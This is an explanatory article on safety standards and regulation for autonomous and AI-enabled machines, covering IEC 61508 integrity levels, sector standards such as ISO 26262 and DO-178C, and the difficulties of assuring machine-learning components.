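# Safety standards and regulation for autonomous and AI-enabled systems

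## Who writes safety rules for AI-enabled machines, and what force the rules have

Engineers, certifiers and governments use safety standards and regulations to decide whether a machine is safe enough to put to work when software makes some of its decisions. These rules cover road vehicles, factory and warehouse robots, aircraft, medical devices and ships, and some now also cover general-purpose AI models, which have no particular machine or task. Most of the rules for machines grew out of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective electrical, electronic or software functions working correctly. Examples of these functions are an emergency stop and a trip that shuts a valve when pressure climbs too high. Engineers developed functional safety for hardware that wears out and for software that programmers specify line by line. Many newer machines also contain software that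 learned its behaviour from data, and the bodies that write the rules have not yet settled how to judge it.

### Standards, regulations and guidance

A standard is a document agreed by a recognised body under a published procedure. A company may ignore it unless something else obliges it to comply. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the parent standard of functional safety, IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), whose front matter describes IEC publications as "recommendations for international use". A regulation is law, and the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a technical regulation, separately from a standard, as a document that lays down product characteristics "with which compliance is mandatory". Guidance is advice, usually from a regulator,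 on how to meet a requirement set elsewhere. A company that departs from guidance breaks no rule, though it may have to show that its own method works as well.

Many voluntary standards carry more force than the word "voluntary" suggests, because regulators, customers and courts rely on them. British law requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses standards to decide what that means for systems such as the shutdown system of a chemical plant. HSE's *Functional safety* page describes the British edition of IEC 61508 as "the general benchmark of good practice". Its *Guidance for retrospective application*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, recognises IEC 61511, the process-industry version, as relevant good practice when HSE assesses legal compliance. A slide deck from IEC (2022) presents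 this use of standards as a general trend among safety regulators.

A contract can impose a standard directly by requiring compliance. In an old trade article by Lewis, Bob Smith of Hima Sella, one of the first British companies certified under IEC 61508, reported that more and more specifiers were doing this in new contracts. A court hearing an injury claim can also treat a standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is formally presumed to have met the law.

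### What a technical report can do that a standard cannot, and the reverse

IEC and its sister organisation ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publish several types of document. National standards bodies do the voting, and the countries that have committed to active work on a committee (the "P-members") carry the most weight. The 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' procedural rulebook, sets a different bar for each type. From lightest to heaviest:

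- A **technical report (TR)** gives information only. It may contain no requirements, recommendations or permissions, and a simple majority of the P-members voting is enough to publish it.
- A **publicly available specification (PAS)** answers an urgent market need. It may contain requirements, and it too needs only a simple majority. After six years at most, the committee must convert it into another type of document or it lapses. Two competing PAS on the same subject may exist side by side.
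- A **technical specification (TS)** suits a subject still under development, or one on which the committee could not agree a full standard. It may contain requirements and needs a two-thirds majority. Competing specifications are possible here as well, but a TS has no fixed maximum life.
- An **International Standard** goes to all national bodies for a vote. It passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee then makes technical changes, the text normally faces another vote on the same terms.

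By default, the ballots and comment periods for a full standard add up to 38 weeks, excluding drafting, while a PAS can go through on a single eight-week publication ballot. Drafts of a full standard also have to reach consensus in committee, which the Directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leadership judges whether a draft has reached consensus, and objectors have a right to a hearing but no veto. A published standard therefore records what a group of experts and their national bodies could agree on, and does not measure how safe the resulting machines are.

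The type of document matters especially for AI, because much of the material has not yet become a full standard. The main international document on AI inside protective functions is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469. It is a technical report, so manufacturers can learn from it but cannot comply with it, and certifiers cannot certify against it. A technical specification in several parts, TS 22440, is being developed. Part 1 is to contain requirements, according to the project page for DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the planned German edition. Part 3, which shares TR 5469's title and covers examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

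Road vehicles are in a similar position. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, contains requirements, but its six-year term ends in 2030. *ISO IEC ITU coordination*, a February 2026 list of new work items from ISO, IEC and ITU, includes proposals for Parts 1 and 2 of the same document, both again as PAS. IEC 61508 is a full standard, but its second edition dates from 2010. The *Standards Development* page of the 61508 Association, a British industry group that helps with the revision, lists the third edition as expected in early 2027.

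### The bodies and what they cover

| Body | What it is | What it covers here |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | Worldwide federation of national standards bodies | Road vehicles, machinery, robots, ships, medical devices |
| IEC | ISO's electrical and electronic counterpart | IEC 61508 and other electrical safety standards |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Joint AI committee of ISO and IEC | AI in general, including TR 5469 and TS 22440 |
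| IEC SC 65A | IEC subcommittee on industrial measurement and control | IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Joint AI committee of two European standards bodies | Standards in support of the EU AI Act |
| UNECE WP.29 | United Nations forum in which governments agree vehicle rules | UN Regulations for road vehicles |
| SAE International | Association of mobility engineers, based in the US | Cars, trucks and aerospace, including the driving levels |
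| EUROCAE | European aviation standards organisation | Aircraft and air traffic systems, with joint SAE work on machine learning |
| UL | US safety standards organisation with a sister company that tests and certifies | UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous products |
| IEEE | International association of electrical and computing engineers | IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design of autonomous systems |
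| NIST | US government institute for measurement and standards | The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework |
| SAC | China's national standards administration | National standards, some mandatory (GB) and some recommended (GB/T) |

Most of these bodies cannot compel anyone to follow their rules. The exceptions are WP.29, whose regulations bind the countries that choose to apply them, and SAC, whose GB standards are compulsory in China. Some bodies also adopt texts written by others. For example, the European electrotechnical body CENELEC adopted the 2010 edition of IEC 61508's definitions unchanged, and its member countries had until 2013 to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

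The committees that write standards have overlapping responsibilities. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) found three committees with published or planned standards on risk management, including SC 42, the AI committee that ISO and IEC had set up only in October 2017. They warned that such duplication leads to inconsistency. AI in functional safety also falls within the remit of two committees. SC 65A maintains IEC 61508, but SC 42 prepared TR 5469.

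Checking a product against a rule is called conformity assessment, and it is separate from writing the rule. The IEC leaves this to independent certification bodies. The law lets the makers of many products do the assessment themselves and sign a declaration, but for more dangerous products it often requires an independent body to read the design file, test samples or audit the factory.

Type approval is stricter, and is common for cars in Europe, Japan and other places that apply the UN Regulations. A government authority examines a representative vehicle before sale, and its approval covers every vehicle the maker builds to the same design. In the United States, carmakers instead certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator tests some of them afterwards and can order a recall. Both systems depend on being able to tell whether vehicles have the same design, which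 is harder when the maker can send new software to a vehicle overnight.

### Hazard, harm and tolerable risk

The basic vocabulary is easiest to follow with an example, such as a robot that carries shelves around a warehouse and uses a camera and a neural network to detect people walking there.

IEC 61508 defines **harm** as physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A **hazard** is a potential source of harm, such as a moving robot that weighs a few hundred kilograms. **Risk** combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare crushing injury and a frequent bruise may be comparable risks. **Safety** is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". By this definition, a safe robot may still hurt someone, as long as the injuries are rare and mild enough that the remaining risk is tolerable.

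The requirement therefore depends on the meaning of "tolerable", which the documents define slightly differently. IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk as risk accepted in a context "based on the current values of society", as reproduced in Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*. Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary, traces the wording to an ISO/IEC guide of 1999. TR 5469 replaces the values of society with "the current state of the art". The difference could matter for AI. Suppose a warehouse robot uses the best person detector on the market, but the detector still misses people more often than the public would accept. Under TR 5469's wording, the robot's maker can argue that the remaining risk is tolerable because nobody can do better. Under IEC 61508's definition, the risk is not tolerable, and the robot should stay out of the warehouse or work behind a fence.

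Neither wording includes a number. The 61508 Association's *High integrity safety systems and the IEC61508 group of standards* (2018), a presentation for company directors, states that because the standard contains no set value, the board of the company that uses the equipment decides what risk of death its employees will face. National law may narrow that choice, but engineers start from a target that someone else has chosen.

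They then reduce the risk until it meets the target, in a fixed order of preference. Safer design comes first (a lighter, slower robot), then guards and protective devices, then information for users, such as floor markings and training. Functional safety belongs to the middle step. It relies on safety functions, each of which reaches or maintains a safe state when a particular hazard arises. The warehouse robot's safety function, for example, stops it before it touches someone. IEC 61508 also defines a scale of integrity levels for how dependable such a function must be.

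### Learned components

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. To build a person detector, developers choose a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, and feed it labelled images. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The resulting description of a person is spread across the weights, not written in any line of code, and it depends on which images the developers collected. If the data leave out an important case, the network may get that case wrong even though every part of the system is in working order. Bloomfield and colleagues saw a harmless example while testing a self-driving golf cart indoors. The network often labelled a panel printed with the back of a car as a "bed", most likely because of the white space around the car.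 Further training can change the network's behaviour again. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning a network for a new task changes its weights and so makes earlier proofs about it obsolete.

### The driving levels

For road vehicles one more set of terms comes up constantly. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to who does what. The levels in the middle are the ones that cause regulators most trouble:

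- At **Level 2** the system steers and controls speed, while a human driver watches the road and supervises it the whole time.
- At **Level 3** the system does all of the driving in the conditions it was built for, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request.
- At **Level 4** the system does all of the driving in those conditions and, if it cannot go on, brings the vehicle to a stable stop without anyone's help.

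The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a system was built for, such as road type, weather and speed. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software together are called an automated driving system (ADS).

A higher J3016 level does not mean a more capable machine. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, and SAE International notes that a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather must meet much greater technical demands. The manufacturer assigns the level, so it is not a certification. J3016 imposes no requirements, and its use is "entirely voluntary". Even so, the US Department of Transportation adopted the levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, a step that Heavy Duty Trucking said made J3016 the de facto global standard. ISO publishes the same text as a publicly available specification (PAS), and DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions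 for terms related to driving automation systems* lists the next edition as a technical specification.

### One robot, many documents

The driving levels do not apply to the warehouse robot, because J3016 covers roads open to the public. Many other documents do. ISO 12100 covers risk assessment for machinery in general, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks such as this robot. If the robot also has an arm, ISO 10218 on industrial robots also applies. For the control system that performs the protective stop, the maker would use ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061, the machinery version of IEC 61508. IEC TS 62998-1 covers sensors that protect people. TR 5469 covers the neural network itself, and TS 22440 is to follow.

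Those are all voluntary. The legal requirements depend on where the robot is used. In the European Union, it must satisfy the Machinery Directive or, from 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act may also apply, depending on whether the detector counts as a "safety component". In the United States, the maker would probably follow R15.08, a voluntary national standard for industrial mobile robots, while the warehouse owner has a general legal duty to keep the workplace safe.

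How much of the AI material the maker needs depends on whether the neural network performs a safety function. Many such robots carry a laser scanner that stops the motors when anything comes too close, regardless of the neural network's output. The scanner then performs the safety function and the network only helps the robot plan its route around people, so the maker can rely on long-established standards for the safety function. If the maker removes the scanner and lets the network trigger the stop, the network becomes part of the safety function. As of December 2026, the international guidance written specifically about AI in functional safety consists of a technical report that contains no requirements and a successor that was still in draft in spring 2026.

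## How functional safety works: integrity levels and the safety life cycle

IEC 61508 requires a manufacturer whose software triggers a protective stop to show that the stop does the right thing and, as a separate requirement, that it will work when needed. IEC's 2005 introduction to the standard uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, a switch cuts the motor and applies a brake. A hazard analysis determines what this safety function must do, which in this case is to apply the brake before the cover has risen more than 5 mm and stop the blade within a second. A risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, based on how badly a failure would injure the operator (a lost hand or only a bruise) and how often the operator lifts the cover (many times a day or less than once a month). The standard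 calls this dependability safety integrity and grades it in four levels, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest.

Safety integrity levels grew out of doubts about computers. Before the 1980s, plants built their shutdown logic from electromechanical relays. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that when programmable controllers arrived, many engineers questioned whether they were fit for safety work. Software faults could stay hidden for long periods until a particular condition triggered them, the logic was easy to change, and the industry had no accepted way of developing safety-critical programs. According to Bishop's *SILs and Software*, the British regulator HSE introduced a "level of safety integrity" in its guidelines because programmable systems were likely to contain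 design faults, mainly in software. IEC 61508, whose first edition came out in 1998, extended the idea.

### From a hazard to a safety function

IEC 61508 arranges the work as a safety life cycle of 16 phases, from concept to decommissioning. A vessel that separates gas from liquid in a process plant illustrates the early phases. The engineers start with the plant without any protection, meaning the vessel, its pipes and the ordinary control system that keeps level and pressure steady. The standard's term for the plant itself is the "equipment under control".

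Next they look for hazards, often with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Specialists in design, operation and maintenance go through the drawings section by section and combine properties such as flow, pressure and temperature with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "more pressure" at the vessel, they might identify an outlet valve closing by mistake as a cause, and a burst vessel and an explosion as the consequences. They estimate how often this would happen and compare that with the frequency that the company or regulator will tolerate. According to Lundteigen, offshore oil and gas companies often tolerate the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the control room, no more than once in 10,000 years.

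If the hazard is too frequent, the engineers divide the necessary reduction among several protective measures. A mechanical relief valve counts towards the total but gets no SIL, because functional safety standards do not cover the design of purely mechanical equipment. In layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a common method for this step, engineers may credit the ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction, since a larger credit would rate it as highly as a proper safety function. They then multiply the contributions, which is only valid if the measures fail independently. Two measures that rely on the same pressure sensor can fail together, so they reduce the hazard's frequency by less than the calculated product.

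### The four levels in numbers

The scale has two versions because safety functions differ in how often they have to act. The first version covers functions that have to act less than once a year on average, such as closing a shutdown valve that may sit idle for years. It uses the average probability that the function fails when needed, called the probability of failure on demand (PFD). The second covers functions that act more often or continuously, as much railway signalling does, and uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

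| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. The scale stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because IEC considers these the best that a single, relatively complex system can currently achieve. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation.

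Suppose the outlet valve closes by mistake once in two years, and the company will tolerate a burst vessel once in 10,000 years. A safety function is to detect the rising pressure and shut the inlet. The highest failure probability it may have is the tolerable frequency divided by the frequency of demands:

PFD = (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2) = 2/10,000 = 0.0002

The function may therefore fail on no more than 2 demands in 10,000, or one of the 5,000 demands expected in 10,000 years. This probability, 0.0002, falls in the table's SIL 3 band. If a SIL 3 function is too expensive, the engineers can add an independent relief valve that fails once in 100 demands. The electronic function may then fail on up to 2 demands in 100, which requires only SIL 1.

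A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. A pressure sensor sold with a SIL 3 certificate is suitable for use in a SIL 3 function, but installing it does not make the function SIL 3.

### Random and systematic failure

Engineers can calculate a failure probability for hardware because hardware wears out at a rate they can estimate. Suppose a shutdown valve sticks open once in 100 years on average. Nobody notices until the next test, so with yearly tests the fault stays hidden for about half a year on average. The probability that the valve is stuck at any given moment is roughly 0.01 per year × 0.5 years = 0.005. That is low enough for SIL 2 but 25 times too high for the vessel. To reach 0.0002 with this valve alone, the company would have to test it every two weeks. Adding a second valve in series would be more practical. Lundteigen points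 out that more frequent testing only compensates for unreliable equipment and does not make it more reliable.

The standard also limits the SIL a design can reach, however low its calculated likelihood of failure. A complex device, such as a programmable controller, in which 60 to 90 percent of failures are either harmless or detected by the device itself can support no more than SIL 1 when used alone. SIL 2 requires an arrangement that still works after one device has failed, and SIL 3 requires one that still works after two have failed. A maker can get simpler limits by basing its failure rates on service records, for which Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate that, and a hardware or software upgrade during that time can make the data invalid.

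All of this concerns random hardware failure. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in how the system was designed, made or used. A programmer may enter the wrong pressure limit, or the specification may leave out what should happen during start-up. The failure then occurs every time the same conditions return, in every copy of the product. A redundant controller running the same program gives no protection, because it makes the same mistake at the same moment. According to TR 5469, functional safety shifted its focus towards systematic failures as software took over safety functions from hardware.

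In principle, engineers could estimate the rate of systematic failures by testing. If a program fails with probability *p* on each demand, the chance that it survives *n* independent demands without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*, so engineers need about 3/*p* demands without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure probability is no higher than *p*. By the same arithmetic, supporting a claim of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, would take about 30 million hours of operation, or some 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure. Engineers can divide those hours among many copies of the program, but the inputs must resemble those in service and the program must stay the same throughout.

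According to IEC, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". IEC 61508 instead prescribes ways of working that should keep such failures out, and makes them more demanding as the SIL rises. A maker that meets all the requirements may treat the target figure for its safety function as achieved. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that the standard deliberately leaves out probabilities for systematic failure. Instead, each piece of hardware or software has a "systematic capability", a grade with no associated failure rate that expresses how suitable the piece is for a function at a given SIL.

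A claim of SIL 3 therefore combines a calculation about hardware with a judgement about how people developed the system. The term "SIL 3 software" does not mean that anyone has measured the software failing less than once in ten million hours. This distinction matters for learned components because most of their dangerous errors are systematic. For example, gaps in a person detector's training data cause the same errors in every copy, and the hardware calculation does not account for them.

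### The prescribed techniques

The hardware and software parts of IEC 61508 contain tables that grade techniques at each SIL. A developer must use a "mandatory" technique and must explain any decision to leave out a "highly recommended" one. The developer can replace a "recommended" technique with a comparable one without explanation, but must justify using any technique marked "not recommended".

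Some techniques are recommended only at higher integrity levels. In Lundteigen's adaptation of one software table, static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it, has no recommendation at SIL 1 or 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. Other techniques apply at every level but must be applied more thoroughly at higher ones. Hardware developers must document every step of development at every level, but the required effectiveness is low at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4.

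Many of the software rules are meant to keep programs simple enough to check completely. They discourage features such as recursion, pointers and unconditional jumps, which make it hard to work out what a program will do. Controller makers pass such limits on to their customers. ABB's safety manual for one of its controllers allows customers to program SIL 3 functions as block diagrams or in a restricted text language without loops. It allows sequential charts, which show a process as a series of steps, only up to SIL 2. IEC also applies the software part of the standard to compilers, testing tools and other software that developers use to build a safety system.

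Development follows the "V-model", named after the shape of its diagram. Developers work down the left side, turning requirements into an architecture, then modules, then code. They then work up the right side, testing the modules, the integrated software and finally the whole system, each against the specification at the same height on the left. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the requirement that software shall trip a reactor on high pressure becomes a named pressure transmitter, a numbered input card and channel, and a command to a named valve. An assessor can trace these links in either direction. According to *Collected stopgap measures*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, software development under the standard involves almost 60 documentation requirements.

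### Checking, running and changing the system

At the end of each life-cycle phase, engineers verify that its output matches what the previous phase specified. Once the system is fully installed, they validate it against the original safety requirements with on-site tests. A system can pass every verification step and still fail validation, for instance if a pressure sensor is on the wrong side of a valve.

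Someone independent of the project also carries out a functional safety assessment. A stricter SIL requires a more independent assessor, up to one from a separate organisation. IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, proposes assessments at five stages. The assessment before start-up and the repeated assessments during operation are mandatory. The assessors spot-check the main documents, such as the hazard study and the safety requirements, and interview staff. Lundteigen estimates that one or two people need a few days to prepare and one or two days for the visit.

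The system may then operate for 10 to 30 years. The owner records every failure, separates dangerous failures from harmless ones and recalculates the failure probability from its own data. If the function has become less dependable than its SIL requires, the owner tests it more often or replaces equipment.

Any modification sends the work back to whichever earlier phase it affects. Even a new pressure limit, or a transmitter with a different measuring range, may reopen the hazard analysis. This is practical in a process plant, where the shutdown system changes only occasionally and an engineer can trace what each change affects. It would be a heavy burden for a company that retrains its software every few weeks.

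### How other industries adapted the scheme

The IEC wrote IEC 61508 partly as a base for other standards, and committees in several industries have since produced versions with their own scales of integrity levels. Manufacturers that sell components to several industries tend to use IEC 61508 itself. Plant owners and engineering companies mostly use the version for their industry and buy certified parts.

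| Field | Standard | Levels, lowest to strictest | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | IEC 61511 | SIL 1 to 4 | Gap between the actual and the tolerable risk |
| Machinery | IEC 62061 | SIL 1 to 3 | Severity, exposure, likelihood of the event, chance of avoiding harm |
| Machinery | ISO 13849-1 | Performance level a to e | Severity, exposure, chance of avoiding harm |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 | ASIL A to D | Severity, exposure, controllability |
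| Railways | EN 50126, EN 50128, EN 50129 | SIL 1 to 4 | Tolerable rate of each hazard |
| Aircraft software | DO-178C | Level E to A | Worst effect of a failure |

The levels look alike but do not convert neatly, since each industry sets them by a different method and attaches different duties to them.

**Road vehicles.** ISO 26262 replaces the SIL with the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Engineers rate a possible malfunction in a particular driving situation for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4, how often the situation arises) and controllability (C1 to C3, how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm). The standard gives the resulting ASIL in a table, but adding the three numbers produces the same answer: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. Complete loss of braking at motorway speed scores S3, E4 and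 C3, which makes it ASIL D. If drivers could normally keep control, the malfunction would score C2 and drop to ASIL C.

An ASIL can thus be lower when a driver is likely to prevent harm after a malfunction. A driverless car mostly lacks this safeguard, so the same malfunction may need a stricter level than in an ordinary car. Engineers derive a safety goal from each hazard, then derive hardware and software requirements from the goals. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale et al., 2020) describes how developers then take the software requirements through the V-model, down to tests of individual units. Depending on the level, those tests must exercise every statement in the code, every branch, or every condition that can change a decision. The standard covers only hazards from malfunctioning electronics, so it does not cover a camera system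 that works as designed but misreads the road.

**Machinery.** ISO 13849 was already widely used when IEC 62061 introduced a scheme closer to IEC 61508, and both remain in use. ISO 13849-1 grades control systems by performance level and also covers hydraulic and pneumatic parts. Its levels d and e correspond to SIL 2 and SIL 3 in the rate of dangerous failures.

**Railways.** The European railway standards cover the overall process (EN 50126), software (EN 50128) and safety-related electronic systems (EN 50129). In 2023 CENELEC published EN 50716 to succeed EN 50128. SIL 4 is common in signalling because little else prevents two trains on the same track from colliding. Some other industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a function that dependable.

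**Aviation.** Aircraft software standards developed largely separately from IEC 61508. The first version of DO-178 appeared in 1982, well before IEC 61508, and the current one, DO-178C, dates from 2011. It sets the level by the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft, from none (Level E) to catastrophic (Level A), and assigns no failure probability to the software. The developer must meet 26 objectives at Level D and 71 at Level A, with more of them checked independently at the higher levels. Tests must execute every statement at Level C, and at Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Like IEC 61508, DO-178C judges software mainly by how people developed and tested it.

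### The evidence behind the techniques

Each SIL is ten times stricter than the one below it, but the standard offers no evidence that SIL 3 techniques leave a tenth as many dangerous faults as SIL 2 techniques. IEC says its requirements on systematic faults are based on "experience and judgement" from industry.

Critics have long objected to this. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, an exchange on the same safety engineers' mailing list, one participant complained that the field believes a process will lead to reliable code, and asked for the evidence. The respondent cited the entire project histories of Praxis, a British software company, and modern civil aerospace. In the approach the respondent defended, developers use formal (mathematical) methods to establish that the design fulfils the requirements, the source code fulfils the design, and the object code fulfils the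 source code. The respondent was astonished that people with software expertise still denied that this works.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that rigorous development makes no difference, but it is a weaker defence of the tables. A company that proves properties of its code probably also has skilled staff, stable requirements and customers willing to pay for the work, so its record cannot isolate the effect of any one technique. Nor does the record show that the steps between levels are the right size. Another problem, which Ladkin raises in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508* (2010), is that the tables mix very general techniques with very specific ones. "Formal methods" covers hundreds of techniques, from ways of writing specifications to ways of analysing machine code, whereas "reliability block diagrams" is a single method of calculation. Two developers can both report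 using formal methods after doing very different amounts of work, so comparing their failure records would reveal little about which technique helped.

Good software techniques also cannot fix a bad requirement. *Collected stopgap measures* explains that system engineers define the safety functions and software developers build what they receive, although in practice the two groups negotiate. If the system engineers overlook a hazard, the developers may build software that meets SIL 4 but does not protect against that hazard.

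Better evidence may come from railways, where thousands of signalling units built to SIL 4 are now in service. Engineers can use the units' operating history to estimate how often they fail dangerously, including systematic failures, although the records have gaps. Even a favourable result would concern software that people specified and wrote line by line, so it could not be assumed to hold for software trained on data.

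## Why learned software does not fit functional safety: the argument and its critics

IEC 61508 lets engineers assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to a learned component in the same way as to any other. As *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains, the hazard analysis treats the controller as a black box, so a nursing robot that carries patients needs a SIL whether people wrote its software or trained it. The difficulty comes later, when the maker must show that the component meets the level. A common argument holds that the maker cannot do so, for five reasons:

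1. Engineers need a specification to check software against, and a task such as recognising a pedestrian has no complete one.
2. Each safety requirement must trace to the code that fulfils it, and a network's weights do not divide up that way.
3. Tests that exercise all of the code may still cover very few of the possible inputs.
4. A network can perform worse when the world differs from its training data.
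5. Testing alone cannot show failure rates as low as the stricter levels require.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in functional safety, lists similar problems. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, goes further and predicts that machine learning's economic benefits will stay "sharply limited" because the technology is so hard to integrate into safety-critical uses. The five premises support a narrower conclusion, that a maker cannot use the standard's methods to demonstrate a SIL for a machine-learning component, even if the component is very safe.

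### A pedestrian has no complete definition

The V-model assumes that developers can specify everything a component must do and then check each stage of the work against that specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, asked what the specification would be for recognising a pedestrian. Rules cover only part of the task. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, give the example that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This rule misses a person in a wheelchair whose head is hidden behind something. Another rule is that an object eight feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but most shorter objects aren't pedestrians either. The rules also depend on words such as "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define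 in pixels as "pedestrian" is.

Training images take the place of the missing specification, but unlike a specification, they cover only the examples in the training set, not every possible input. Even if a network labels all of those images correctly, the result is not an independent check, because the same images determined its behaviour.

Some learned components avoid this problem. According to ISO/IEC, a model can be transparent and complete enough for functional safety where a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its outputs. Engineers can also write exact requirements for a whole vehicle. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a rule that an automated car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. To apply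 this rule, the car still has to detect the other road user.

Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write the strongest partial specification they can, together with a specification of the data. A partial specification could say, for example, that moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right in an image should not change the software's answer. Developers can check that rule automatically on any number of images, without having anyone label the shifted copies.

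### Weights do not trace back to requirements

An assessor can trace a requirement for a conventional shutdown system from the specification to a particular piece of code, but cannot do the same for the requirement "detect wheelchair users" in a pedestrian detector, because no identifiable group of weights corresponds to it. Researchers may find parts of a trained network that seem to have distinct functions, but Salay and colleagues point out that retraining on slightly different data can rearrange these parts arbitrarily. Engineers therefore cannot work out which functions a retraining affects. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) conclude that engineers must revalidate the whole system after every retraining.

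Morikawa and Matsubara rated four tools that explain a network's outputs on how well they support four development activities, including specification, consistency checking and white-box testing (testing with knowledge of the internals). They rated none of the tools better than "partially capable" for any activity. Salay and Czarnecki add that an explanation counts as safety evidence only if it describes the model's actual reasoning. Some systems instead learn to produce the justification a person might give, which can sound convincing but have little to do with how the network reached its answer.

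Engineers can keep some traceability by dividing the work among several networks. The typical self-driving architecture in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight separate computer vision components, so engineers can at least trace a requirement to one of them. An "end-to-end" network, which turns camera images directly into steering commands, has no such division. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end designs.

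### Testing the code does not test the inputs

Executing every statement and branch is a reasonable test of a conventional program, which usually handles different situations in different branches. A typical image network, however, performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so testing it on one photograph of an empty road can execute nearly all of its code.

An input as small as a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number about 24,000 digits long. Most would look like noise, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to test. The National Academies report notes that any two images tend to be far apart when compared pixel by pixel, which makes it hard even to define how well a data set covers the possibilities. Another way to measure coverage is to list what can go wrong. *Organization of machine learning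 based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) cites one such list for computer vision that had reached 1,470 hazards.

A model can also score well on tests while relying on a bad rule. The National Academies committee describes a classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. Test images from the same source would show the same pattern, so the classifier would pass. Testers can expose the problem by changing the backgrounds, if they think to do so.

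### The world can move away from the training data

A network's error rate can rise even when nothing has broken and its weights have not changed. The National Academies committee gives three causes. The training data may leave out part of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system was built for. Developers may have trained the network on simulations that differ from reality. Or cases that were rare in training may become common, as when a hospital that treats many military veterans installs an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients.

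Conventional programs can also fail when conditions change. For example, a pressure limit may become wrong when a plant switches to a new chemical. But engineers wrote that limit down, so they can review it when the plant changes, while many of a network's assumptions are implicit in its training data.

One remedy is to make the system stop when conditions fall outside the ODD. But detecting fog or an unfamiliar object may itself require a learned component, which also makes errors. Networks tend to learn only the features that their training task requires, so they may fail to flag an object that is new in some other respect. The committee concluded that developers cannot fully check this kind of detection before deployment, because they would need to know every important way future conditions might differ from the training data.

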